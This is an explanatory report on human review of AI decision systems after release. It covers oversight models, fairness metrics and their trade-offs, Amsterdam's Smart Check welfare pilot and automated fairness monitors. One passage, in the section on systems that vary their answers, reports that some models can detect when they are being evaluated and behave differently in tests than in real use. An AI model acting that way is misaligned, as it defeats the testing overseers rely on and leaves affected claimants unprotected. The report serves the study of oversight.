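# Human review of AI systems after release: what it catches that testing beforehand misses

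## What it means for a person to be "on the loop"

A person is "on the loop" when an AI system acts without their approval but they monitor its results and can step in if it goes wrong. Public bodies and companies let AI systems decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, a job interview or a welfare payment, and a system that did well in testing can still treat people unfairly once it handles real cases. One safeguard is to have a person approve every decision. Where the decisions are too many or too fast for that, an organisation can use human-on-the-loop oversight instead. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI described it alongside two other forms of oversight, human-in-the-loop and human-in-command, in its 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

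Suppose a woman applies to her city for housing benefit. An automated system compares her payslips with her tax record and finds that they do not match. The rules allow the city to withhold her payment while an investigator looks into the mismatch.

With a person in the loop, the system can only propose holding the payment. A caseworker reads the payslips and signs or refuses, and nothing happens to the claimant until then. datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open-data portal, uses a similar benefit claim as its example and calls this the most conservative model. With a person on the loop, the system holds the payment by itself. The caseworker may see the hold on a screen and lift it, or may never see it. With a person in command, the head of the department decides whether the city should use the system on housing benefit, how large a mismatch justifies a hold, and when to switch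 the system off.

Writers disagree about how much "on the loop" covers. The expert group's definition included intervention during a system's design as well as monitoring of its operation, while datos.gob.es uses the term only for real-time monitoring. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer a clearer test based on what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision results, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If the decision goes out anyway, but the person could have stopped or changed it, the person is on the loop and works as a switch. By that test, a caseworker who must click "approve" on every hold is in the loop even if she reads none of them, and a supervisor with ten minutes to veto a hold is on the loop.

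Putting a person on the loop guarantees little by itself. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes set-ups in which the person can stop the process but cannot correct its result. People in such a passive role may tire, lack the courage to stop the machine, or fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it.

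### Live supervision and later review

A person on the loop may supervise decisions live, with the power to intervene before they take effect, or review results that have accumulated over days or months. Baum and Laux call these two jobs synchronous and asynchronous, and distinguish them by whether the person can still act in time, however many hours pass. If the city collects a week's payment holds and someone reads the batch before any of them takes effect, the review is synchronous despite the delay. If someone reads the same batch a week after the holds take effect, the payments have already stopped. The reviewer can have the money repaid, but only after the claimants' rent was due. The review has a larger effect on future claims, because it can lead to a changed threshold or a retrained model.

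*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, concentrates on real-time oversight because that is when an operator can still prevent the harm. This is hard to dispute in the case of the woman with rent to pay. But a supervisor who sees holds one at a time has almost no chance of noticing that the system stops payments to blameless young claimants twice as often as to blameless older ones, because that pattern appears only in the totals. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore places the monitoring of fairness between groups in longer-term oversight, which uses aggregate data over days or weeks. The discussion below is mainly about later review, and covers live supervision where speed matters.

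Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. In real-time oversight a person corrects or halts single outputs, as when a radiologist fixes an AI-written report on one patient. Systemic oversight changes the system or the organisation around it: a designer notices that a model's performance is drifting across many patients and retrains it. Compliance oversight enforces law and contract, and the example is a hospital's compliance officer who uses patient reports to order retraining. In the benefits office these would be the caseworker at the screen, the analyst who studies a quarter's holds, and the officer who checks that the city meets its legal duties. Later review sits mostly in the systemic and compliance layers. (Gaube and colleagues define compliance monitoring as real-time too, but their own example runs on accumulated reports.)

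The layers are roles, and one person can fill several. A radiologist who corrects a report and then tells the designers that the same mistake keeps coming back has filled two. Baum and Laux see a use in keeping the roles apart, since a caseworker who runs a process all day is badly placed to judge it, and someone independent at the systemic layer can view it from a distance. But dividing the work can also leave gaps. When Gaube and colleagues wrote out the oversight roles for a hiring system, they found a risk that neither of two formally appointed overseers would take responsibility.

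### Disparities and individual violations

Reviewers look for two kinds of fault, which need different evidence. One is bias, which here means a disparity, or a difference between groups in how often they receive a given result or error. A disparity matters most where the groups differ in a protected characteristic, a trait such as sex, ethnic origin or age on which the law forbids discrimination. Suppose the city's system holds one in eight sound claims from people under 30 and one in eighteen from everybody else. Each hold may look defensible when a reviewer opens the file, because every held claim had some mismatch.

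An individual violation is a breach of one person's rights that a reviewer can judge from that person's case, whatever the group figures show. Suppose the system found the mismatch in the woman's income by reading her medical file, which the city had no right to open. The city has breached her rights, even though the system opens medical files equally often for young and old people. Her income really was too high, so the hold was correct, and anyone counting only errors would record her case as a success.

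Researchers also use the term "individual fairness" for the requirement that similar people receive similar predictions, as *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) explains. This requirement still compares people with one another, whereas the medical file would be a violation even if the woman were the only claimant in the city. A disparity is a reason to look further, but it does not determine whether anyone broke the law. Under the four-fifths rule in American employment law, for example, there is evidence of adverse impact if a protected group's selection rate is below 80% of the most favoured group's.

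### Four ways of counting wrong holds

To measure a disparity, the reviewer sorts cases by what the system did and what turned out to be true. A "positive" is a claim the system flagged, here by holding the payment, so it is a bad result for the claimant. The numbers below are invented.

| | Under 30 | 30 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty claims, held (true positives, TP) | 150 | 75 |
| Sound claims, held (false positives, FP) | 100 | 50 |
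| Faulty claims, paid (false negatives, FN) | 50 | 25 |
| Sound claims, paid (true negatives, TN) | 700 | 850 |
| All claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The true rate, the proportion of claims that are actually faulty, is 20% among the young and 10% among the rest, perhaps because younger people change jobs more often and their declared income goes out of date. The table gives four measures. Their names follow Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, except that Lighthouse calls equality of the flag rate "statistical parity".

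| Measure | Formula | Under 30 | 30 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate: how much of the group does the system hold? | (TP+FP)/all | 25% | 12.5% |
| False positive share: how much of the group does it hold wrongly? | FP/all | 10% | 5% |
| False positive rate: how many of the sound claims does it hold? | FP/(FP+TN) | 12.5% | 5.6% |
| False discovery rate: how many of the holds are wrong? | FP/(FP+TP) | 40% | 40% |

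A young claimant with nothing wrong in her papers can correctly complain that she is more than twice as likely to face a hold as an older claimant whose papers are also in order. The department can answer, also correctly, that a hold is just as likely to be justified in either group, at 60 in 100.

People have had this quarrel over COMPAS, a tool used in American criminal justice to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that high-risk ratings were correct about equally often for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the imbalance in errors followed from the property Northpointe was defending, because 51% of black defendants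 in the data were recorded as reoffending, compared with 39% of white defendants.

### Why the measures cannot all match

The argument needs one more quantity, the false negative rate (FNR), which is the proportion of faulty claims that the system misses: FN/(FN+TP), or 25% in both age groups. Write p for the true rate. True positives then make up p × (1 − FNR) of all claims in a group. For every true positive there are FDR/(1 − FDR) false ones, where FDR is the false discovery rate; among the young that is 100 for every 150. Dividing the false positives by the sound claims, which are 1 − p of the total, gives the false positive rate (FPR):

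FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR)

This is Chouldechova's equation, written with the false discovery rate instead of its complement. It gives a false positive rate of 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.75, or 12.5%, for the young and 0.111 × 0.667 × 0.75, or 5.6%, for the older group. Only the first factor differs, and it depends on the true rate, which the city cannot change by tuning its system. To lower the young group's false positive rate to 5.6% while keeping the false discovery rate at 40%, the city would have to reduce the last factor to 0.333. The system would then miss two thirds of the faulty claims from the young, compared with a quarter of those from everyone else.

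When true rates differ, and the system makes at least some true and some false positives in each group, the false positive rate, false discovery rate and false negative rate cannot all be equal across the groups. Even the false positive share and the false positive rate alone cannot both be equal across groups with different true rates unless the system makes no false positives, because the share is the rate multiplied by 1 − p. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a companion result for systems that output a probability instead of a yes or no. They required that a score mean the same in each group, and that people with the same true outcome receive the same average score regardless of group. These conditions can all hold only when prediction is perfect or the true rates are equal.

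These theorems do not support Lighthouse Reports' claim about Amsterdam's welfare model that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition". Suppose the city gets better income data and the system now catches 180 of the 200 faulty claims from the young, with 20 false positives, and 90 of the 100 from the older group, with 10. The false discovery rate and the false negative rate are then both 10% in each group. The gap in false positive rates has shrunk from about seven percentage points to 1.4, and the gaps in flag rate and false positive share are smaller too. But a blameless young claimant is still 2.25 times as likely to be flagged as a blameless older one. A department that reports gaps in percentage points will therefore announce progress that a critic who reports ratios will not see.

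*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) expresses the general relation as an equation. If a score is right on average across the whole population, the weighted sum of the different kinds of unfairness equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by a term for how unevenly the groups divide between the two outcomes. A correction that doesn't change accuracy can therefore only move unfairness from one measure to another, while greater accuracy reduces the total. In the invented office, the better data cut the squared error from 0.081 to 0.028 and the total by about two thirds. Because unfairness against a group on one measure can cancel unfairness in its favour on another, a small total doesn't prove that every gap is small.

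Most offices also wouldn't ask for exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed small gaps and found many possible models that come close to equality on false positives, false negatives and false discoveries at once, even when true rates differ moderately. The improved benefits system is one such case, if the city accepts a gap of two points.

Somebody still has to choose which gap matters most, and that depends on what happens to a person who is flagged. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that missed cases may matter most when a screening test leads only to a second look, and false positives may matter most when the result is detention. For means-tested claimants, a stopped rent payment seems much closer to detention than to a second look.

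A department also can't avoid the choice by testing everything. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify a model as fair.

The measures also require different information. The flag rate needs only a log of the holds. The false discovery rate and the false positive share also need the result of each investigation. The false positive rate requires the number of sound claims among those the system paid without question, which an office that investigates only its holds does not have. Every measure except the flag rate depends on the outcome label, the record of what the right answer turned out to be. If investigators are harsher with young claimants, that bias affects both the label and the "true" rates calculated from it. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a warning from hiring, where Sariola and colleagues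 (2026) resampled the data to equalise the groups' true rates. The usual measures then showed apparent parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

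## What testing before release leaves uncovered

Amsterdam's welfare department tested an algorithm called Smart Check for bias, corrected the bias it found and got a much better result. When the department then used the algorithm on real applicants, it found bias against different people. The city opened its records to journalists, so outsiders can see what each test measured and left out.

Amsterdam's Smart Check picked out welfare applications that seemed to deserve an investigation, a job normally done by caseworkers. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to city hall and in some cases visit their homes, and much-needed payments may be delayed during an investigation. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to city figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an account by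 reporters from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse and the newspaper Trouw. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and be right more often. It also hoped to spare people the debts caused by having to repay benefits, as Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains.

### How the city built and tested the model

The model calculated a risk score from 15 inputs, including an applicant's earlier benefits, total assets and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to the investigators.

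The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than 50% of the training cases "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the label left room for subjective judgement.

Lighthouse Reports obtained these results for the first version of the model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
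| Flag rate | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but better on the last, since a flag on a non-Dutch applicant was more often justified. The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on efficiency.

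Dividing the table's false positive share by its false positive rate gives the proportion of applicants with nothing to investigate, which is 53% for the Dutch and 40% for the others. The remaining 47% and 60% were "investigation worthy". If caseworkers were right to flag only 7%, that share would be far lower in a normal month's applications.

In May 2022 the city tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications the model flagged, and their findings had no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than citizens, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also measured its caseworkers in the same way, which few organisations do. Their errors showed the opposite bias, against women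 and Dutch nationals.

### The correction

The team responded by reweighting the training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others when the model learns. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, set out the usual recipe, which comes from Kamiran and Calders. Each case receives this weight:

weight = share of cases expected if group and outcome were unrelated / share actually observed

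In the invented benefits office, half the claimants are young and 15% of all claims are faulty, so faulty claims from young people would make up 7.5% of all claims if age and faultiness were unrelated. They actually make up 10% (200 of 2,000), so each one counts as 0.75 of a claim. Each faulty claim from an older person counts as 1.5, each sound claim from a young person as 1.06, and each sound claim from an older person as 0.94. In the weighted data, 15% of claims are faulty in both age groups, which makes the model less likely to treat signs that a claimant is young as evidence of a faulty claim.

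Amsterdam's team adjusted the weights in the same directions. Among past cases that deserved investigation, it gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. It did the reverse among cases that did not deserve investigation. In the new test results, the two groups had almost the same false positive share. The model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

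Reweighting can do harm that overall accuracy does not show. Ionescu and colleagues generated 3,000 artificial data sets for each combination of group size and true rate, and compared models with and without the weights. Part of the apparent gain in fairness came from worse predictions for the group with the higher true rate. When that group was also a minority, the share of its true cases that the model missed rose by six percentage points, while overall accuracy barely changed. That rise accounted for about three quarters of the reduction in the gap between groups.

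Their examples come from medicine, where a missed case means a patient goes without care. In welfare screening, a missed case benefits the applicant, and the burden of the correction falls on the group with the lower recorded rate, whose members are flagged more often as a result. Whether that is unjust depends on the labels. If Amsterdam's investigators had been too quick to find fault with non-Western applicants, the weights removed some of that bias. If the labels were accurate, the weights moved part of the burden onto people with Western nationalities. The city had no independent record of the truth to check the labels against.

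### The live pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June through August, while the register lists it as April to July.

The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag a woman than a man, and more likely to wrongly flag a Dutch applicant than a non-Dutch one. Both gaps had reversed since the first test. The model also sent more people to the investigators, although it was meant to send fewer, and it was hardly any better than a caseworker at choosing the right people.

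Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. Some of the team wanted more time, perhaps 12 months, to refine it. In late November Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that the pilot would stop. The city abandoned the project in the autumn of 2024, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The city's rough estimate was that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 on advice from the consultancy Deloitte.

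Applicants still faced bias after the city stopped using the algorithm, because the work went back to caseworkers, whose mistakes also fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. A few weeks before the city stopped, its executive had accepted that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in an algorithm, in a reply to the local audit office (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, 2023). The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times.

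The published accounts disagree about what the caseworkers did during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model "fully replaced" the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. According to the joint article republished by the Pulitzer Center, a human would review each application at the same time as the model. Independent screening of the same 1,600 applications would have given the city a direct comparison between the model and its staff.

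The Algorithm Register entry probably explains the discrepancy. Under the procedure it describes, the model first labelled every application. An enforcement employee then checked whether each flagged application deserved an investigation. Unflagged applications went to the income department, whose staff could still refer them to the investigators. People therefore handled every application, but nobody sorted them independently of the model. On that reading, Lighthouse is right that the comparison was gone. The entry describes the plan, though, and staff may have departed from it.

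On paper, an employee had to agree that each flag made sense before an investigation could start, and the city wrote instructions and ran training to guard against automation bias. The city found the disparity when it compared error rates across the whole pilot.

### Why a good test result did not carry over

The training data contained only people whom somebody had already chosen to investigate. A model trained on it can learn what separates suspicious applications with a real fault from those without one. But the data did not include the far larger number of applicants who never aroused suspicion, and they presumably made up most of the 1,600 people in the pilot.

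A model tuned to be fair on one population can exceed the same limit on unfairness in another. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) tested models on American census data from states not used in training. Models tuned towards equal error rates by two standard methods exceeded the chosen limit in every one of those states. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) recommends that regulators require anyone who reuses a threshold on a new population to justify it for that population.

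The cut-off of 0.56 had the same problem. Suppose the score was an accurate probability on the training data, where about half the cases were worth investigating. A score of 0.56 then meant odds of 1.27 to 1. If only 7% of ordinary applications deserve investigation, the starting odds are 0.075 to 1 instead of 1 to 1. Multiplying these by 1.27 gives odds of about 0.096 to 1, so the city would have been investigating people with only about a 9% chance of a fault. To find applicants with a true 56% chance, it would have had to raise the cut-off to about 0.94.

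The real figures must have differed, since 7% is only the share that caseworkers flagged and nobody knows how many faults they missed. But the direction matches the pilot. Lighthouse Reports found far more false positives relative to false negatives than before, and concluded that the cut-off was too low.

A change in the proportion of faulty applications also affects some fairness measures. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that if only the proportion of true cases within each group changes, error rates such as the false positive rate stay the same, while certain other measures drift even though the model is unchanged. Amsterdam had chosen a measure that drifts, the false positive share, which also depends on the proportion of sound applications. In the first model's results, 53% of Dutch and 40% of non-Dutch applicants had sound applications, and this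 gap partly concealed the difference in error rates. If 93% had been sound in both groups, the false positive shares would have been 24% for Dutch applicants and 41% for non-Dutch applicants. The same model would then have wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 70% more often than Dutch applicants, rather than 29% more often.

Such a change can happen unnoticed over time. The trial used applications from the second year of the pandemic, which were between one and two years old when the pilot began. Jobs, rents and the reasons people needed welfare may have changed by the summer of 2023. None of the published accounts measures this, so it remains a possible cause.

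Testing also misses bias against groups that the testers did not think to check. Among blameless applicants, the first model was already more likely to flag full-time parents than others, and reweighting by nationality widened the gap. The city never saw this because, unlike the journalists, it had not looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned before the pilot that the correction could leave bias against people with certain combinations of traits, such as women with a migration background. Every extra trait multiplies the number of combinations and leaves fewer people in each, so testing them all soon becomes impractical.

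People may also change what they do once a system is in use. An enforcement employee who receives a flagged file may be suspicious from the start, while a colleague in the income department may check unflagged files less carefully and refer fewer of the faulty ones. Applicants may change their behavior too, because the city published the kinds of information that Smart Check used. Someone who knew that the number of addresses mattered might delay registering a move. There is no evidence that applicants did this during the three-month pilot, but it would be surprising if none did over several years, and tests on old applications cannot measure it.

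### Explaining the reversal

These mechanisms make it unsurprising that the pilot produced different results from the tests, but they don't explain why the bias turned against women and Dutch nationals in particular.

Chance may account for some of the 22% gap, which is based only on the applicants, out of 1,600, whom the model wrongly flagged. That group may be too small to establish a difference of that size. The records also have weaknesses. When the city repeated parts of its analysis for Lighthouse Reports, it could not reproduce its original split between training and test data. Its figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its own bias report by more than rounding would explain, although the overall findings were the same.

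The low cut-off explains the surplus of investigations but does not explain the reversal well. A model with a fixed cut-off treats identical applications identically. If its results were nearly equal across groups on one set of applications but unequal on another, either the applicants or the people judging them had changed. Lighthouse Reports takes a similar view, saying that raising the cut-off would easily have dealt with the excess flags but that the new bias is "less straightforward".

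The different proportion of faulty applications does not explain the reversal either. If the reweighted model achieved equal false positive shares on data like those in the table, its false positive rate must have been about 30% higher for non-Dutch applicants, because fewer of them were sound. On ordinary applications, most of which are sound in both groups, this difference would have appeared as a bias against non-Dutch applicants, but the pilot showed the opposite. If a changed population caused the reversal, the new applicants must have differed in some other way. For example, features associated with foreign nationality among suspicious cases may not have been associated with it among ordinary ones. The correction would then have overshot, which could account for the nationality gap. However, the team did not try to correct for sex, so the gap between women and men needs another explanation.

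The remaining possible explanation is the human judgement behind the labels. Caseworkers' errors had fallen on women and Dutch nationals, as the model's did in the pilot. But learning the caseworkers' bias is not enough to explain the model's errors, because the first model learned from the same past investigations and erred in the opposite direction.

A better version of the argument is that the investigators, who decided in both processes whether a flag had been wrong, may have judged men and women differently. For example, the model might flag 100 men and 100 women from groups of equal size, and 50 of each might really have a fault. If the investigators found all 50 faults among the men but only 39 among the women, perhaps because they accepted women's explanations more readily, the records would list 50 wrong flags for men and 61 for women. That is 22% more for women, although the model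 treated the two groups alike. The same leniency would make caseworkers look biased against women too.

This would explain why two different ways of selecting people produced the same pattern. However, city experts also judged the flags in the trial, where the pattern was reversed. The explanation holds only if they judged differently when the outcome had no consequences or when reviewing older files. Nobody has published a test of that. The city could have run one by giving a second group of investigators a sample of pilot files with sex and nationality removed.

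The published evidence therefore doesn't settle the cause. Amsterdam could not tell whether its model was treating women unfairly or its investigators were being lenient with them. That uncertainty was not a good reason to continue the pilot, because a city has to be able to justify how it chooses people to investigate.

### Would a better trial have been enough?

One could object that Amsterdam didn't test well enough. It could have run the model silently, recording the model's outputs while caseworkers carried on as before, and found the faults without exposing anyone to them.

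The city's 2022 trial was close to this. It caught the bias against migrants and men before it harmed any applicants, and it produced the comparison with caseworkers. But it used past applications and an earlier version of the model. The reweighted model was in effect a new system. If the team checked it on the same applications that had revealed the original bias, the check was not independent, because the team had already adjusted the model in response to them.

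A silent run of the final model on the applications arriving in the summer of 2023 would have been better. Counting the flags would have shown within weeks that the model flagged more people than the caseworkers did. The run could also have covered parents, if someone had thought to include them. The critics are partly right, because the city could have learned much of what the pilot taught it without investigating anyone on the model's advice.

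Wrongful flags are harder to identify, because somebody has to investigate the applicant to know that a flag was wrong, and that investigation is the harm the city was trying to avoid. Experts can reread the papers, as they did in the trial, but they have less reason to press for a bank statement or arrange a visit when the review has no consequences, so the resulting labels are less reliable than those the live system will produce. Staff also never see the flags during a silent run, so the flags can't affect how they work.

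Any such result becomes less current after the trial ends. In October 2023, after the pilot, Gemeente Amsterdam had still not worked out how to evaluate its algorithms periodically, and planned to do so over the following year. It also had yet to specify which bias analysis to run, when, and who should run it. If the pilot had shown no problems, Smart Check might have gone into regular use before anyone had decided when to check it again.

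### Systems that vary their answers or recognise a test

Smart Check always gave the same application the same score, but generative AI systems, which write text or produce images, typically give different outputs for the same input. Suppose a city uses one to draft letters about benefits, and it states the wrong appeal deadline in one of every 200 answers to a common question. A tester who asks that question 20 times has a 90% chance of seeing only correct answers. If the system writes 10,000 letters a month answering that question, about 50 people will receive the wrong deadline.

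In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) give this variation as one reason to monitor systems after release. They argue that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings and cannot reproduce the range of things people do with a working system. They want monitoring to confirm that the system works as expected in real conditions, to track unforeseen outputs, and to identify unexpected effects of putting the system into a new or changing setting. These effects would include an enforcement employee's reaction to a flag.

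They also report that some models can detect when they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests and in use. This is a more serious problem than a test that is too small, because repeating a test that the model recognises adds no evidence about how it treats real claimants. A silent run on real applications would be harder to recognise, provided that nothing in the set-up gave it away. Reviewing outputs that have already gone to real people avoids the problem, because those outputs are the behaviour that the tester wanted to predict.

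Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. Their work is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't estimate how much harm testing misses. They also say that monitoring lacks validated methods and even agreed terms, so an organisation cannot make up for weak tests by buying a monitoring product. They recommend adding what monitoring finds to the tests. In Amsterdam, that would have meant adding parenthood to the bias analysis after the journalists showed that it belonged there.

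## What a system can report about its own failures and what it cannot

Some software already compares error rates between groups while a system runs, and other software looks for people whom the system would have treated differently if a trivial detail about them had been different. One argument for human review, that a system cannot flag its own bias or its own breaches of people's rights, is therefore too strong. The monitor is usually a separate program attached to the system, but this hardly matters to an office deciding whether it needs reviewers.

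### Drift alarms and confidence scores

The simplest alarm detects drift, a change over time in the cases that reach a system or in the results it gives. The software stores a baseline, such as the usual share of claims held each week, and raises an alarm when a later week's figure differs from it by more than a set amount. With the caseworkers' usual flag rate as the baseline, this alarm would probably have detected the excess flags early in Amsterdam's pilot.

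A system that has been unfair since its first day will not set off a drift alarm, because the unfairness is part of the baseline. The alarm can also go off when the system is working properly, for example when a factory closes and hundreds of people claim benefits in the same week. Rao and colleagues still list detecting drift among the open challenges in monitoring.

The EDPS recommends confidence scores, which are numbers that indicate how likely an output is to be right. It also wants a welfare system to alert a person when a claimant's income records conflict with the income she declared. But it warns that systems often cannot reliably assess the limits of their own abilities, and that a system may carry on despite registering high uncertainty unless its designers built in a way to hand the case over.

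Better engineering could make confidence scores more reliable, but a score applies only to the question the designers set. A system could correctly report, with 95% confidence, that a claimant's income was too high, and the score would not show that the system had unlawfully read her medical file.

### How a monitor measures a disparity

*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that needs no access to a system's inner workings. It records each person the system assesses and the resulting decision, then updates its estimate of the gap between two groups. In the experiments, an update took less than a millisecond.

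In the invented benefits office, which holds 25% of claims from people under 30 and 12.5% of claims from everyone else, the monitor would work like this:

1. The city chooses the two groups, the result to count (here, a held payment) and the largest gap it will accept.
2. The monitor pairs the first young claimant with the first older one, the second with the second, and so on.
3. A pair scores 1 if the system held only the young claimant's payment, −1 if it held only the older claimant's, and 0 if it treated them alike.
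4. The average score is the estimated gap in flag rates. Over time it settles near 0.125, or 12.5 percentage points.
5. The monitor calculates a margin of error, which shrinks as pairs accumulate.
6. The alarm goes off when the whole range, from the estimate minus the margin to the estimate plus the margin, lies beyond the accepted gap.

For a difference between two rates, the margin is:

margin = √(2 × ln(2/δ) / n)

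Here n is the number of pairs and δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ at 5%, the margin is 27 points after 100 pairs and 8.6 points after 1,000. If the estimate is exactly right, the monitor needs 473 pairs to rule out a gap of zero and 1,312 pairs to show that the gap exceeds five points.

That 5% applies to a single look at the data. A monitor that updates after every pair has thousands of opportunities to raise a false alarm, so Henzinger and colleagues also offer a stricter version whose guarantee covers every update at once, including future ones. The simplest way to do this is to divide the 5% among all the updates. The monitor would then need about 2,550 pairs to rule out a gap of zero, which would take six months at an office with 100 young claimants a week.

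The calculation also assumes that the system's behaviour stays the same. If the city changes its threshold halfway through, the average mixes the old system with the new one. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023) covers systems whose behaviour changes, for instance because people's reactions reinforce an old bias. It adds that outsiders could run such monitors as "trusted third-party fairness watchdogs", since they don't need to know how the system was built.

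In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) connected a monitor of this kind to the European Union's public database of content moderation decisions and examined the Google Play Store in December 2025. The store moderated over 90% of reported Italian and English content automatically throughout the month. For German, the share often fell below 80% but came close to 100% at weekends.

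The researchers suggest that the store may have too few moderators who are fluent in some languages. The weekend pattern looks like the result of staff being off work. But the monitor only measures the difference, so a person still has to check whether a German-speaking developer got a fairer decision on a Tuesday than on a Sunday.

### Searching for similar people treated differently

A comparison of group averages can miss unfairness to one person. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that compares each new decision with all the earlier ones. When nearly identical inputs have produced clearly different outputs, the tool lists the matching cases for experts to examine. It handled systems with more than 100,000 input values and took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per decision. It can only help a claimant if someone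 similar has already applied.

Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight*, avoid this problem by inventing the other person. Their monitor starts with a real applicant's record, changes some details, runs the altered record through the system and compares the two results. It repeats this until time runs out, mostly moving towards records that make the treatment look less fair. Each comparison gets a score:

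fairness score = largest difference allowed between the two results − actual difference

The allowed difference depends on how similar the two records are. Suppose it is five points for two almost identical applicants, and the system gives one 40 and the other 70. The fairness score is 5 − 30 = −25. A negative score proves that the system broke the rule. If the score is positive, the system may still have treated the applicant unfairly, because the search may have missed a worse comparison.

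Biewer and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary university that scores 4,096 applicants for a PhD programme. The monitor flags three, including Alexa, whose score is low enough for rejection. Her invented counterpart differs from her only in having attended the university one place below hers in the official ranking, yet the system scores him high enough to stay in. The software thus identifies the university as the input that made the difference. The employee who oversees admissions then investigates and learns that most students at Alexa's university, but not at her counterpart's, are people of colour.

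Someone also has to define "similar", and Biewer and colleagues call choosing a suitable rule an open research problem. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus explain part of the difficulty in a 2020 *Nature* article, included in Stoyanovich and Wood's university course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. One in five people from sexual or gender minorities report discrimination in hiring, promotion and pay. Two equally able applicants may therefore have different career records, and a monitor that compares those records will treat the applicants as dissimilar.

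### Language models as checkers

A language model can check things that a counting program cannot, such as whether a letter gives an understandable reason for a decision. An office could also have it compare pairs of letters that differ only in the claimant's name.

How much this helps depends on the checker's own errors. In the earlier example, a system writes 10,000 letters a month and gets the appeal deadline wrong in 50 of them. If a second model catches 90% of the wrong letters and mistakenly flags 2% of the correct ones, it will flag 45 wrong letters and 199 correct ones. Staff then have 244 letters to read instead of 10,000, but five claimants still get the wrong deadline.

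The office can measure those error rates by planting wrong deadlines, because the right deadline is on record. It can't measure how many biased letters the checker catches until people agree which letters are biased. If the two models learned from similar text, the checker may pass a biased letter because it would have written the same one. Rao and colleagues list as an open question how to balance automated monitoring with monitoring that people validate.

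### A health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

All these monitors could have run on one widely used American health algorithm without detecting what was wrong with it. Health systems used it to choose patients for programmes offering extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type are applied to roughly 200 million people a year. The algorithm scored patients using their insurance claims, but not their race. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for consideration, and doctors were prompted to consider anyone above the 55th.

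*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared an algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their medical records. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Giving equally sick patients the same chance of selection would have raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

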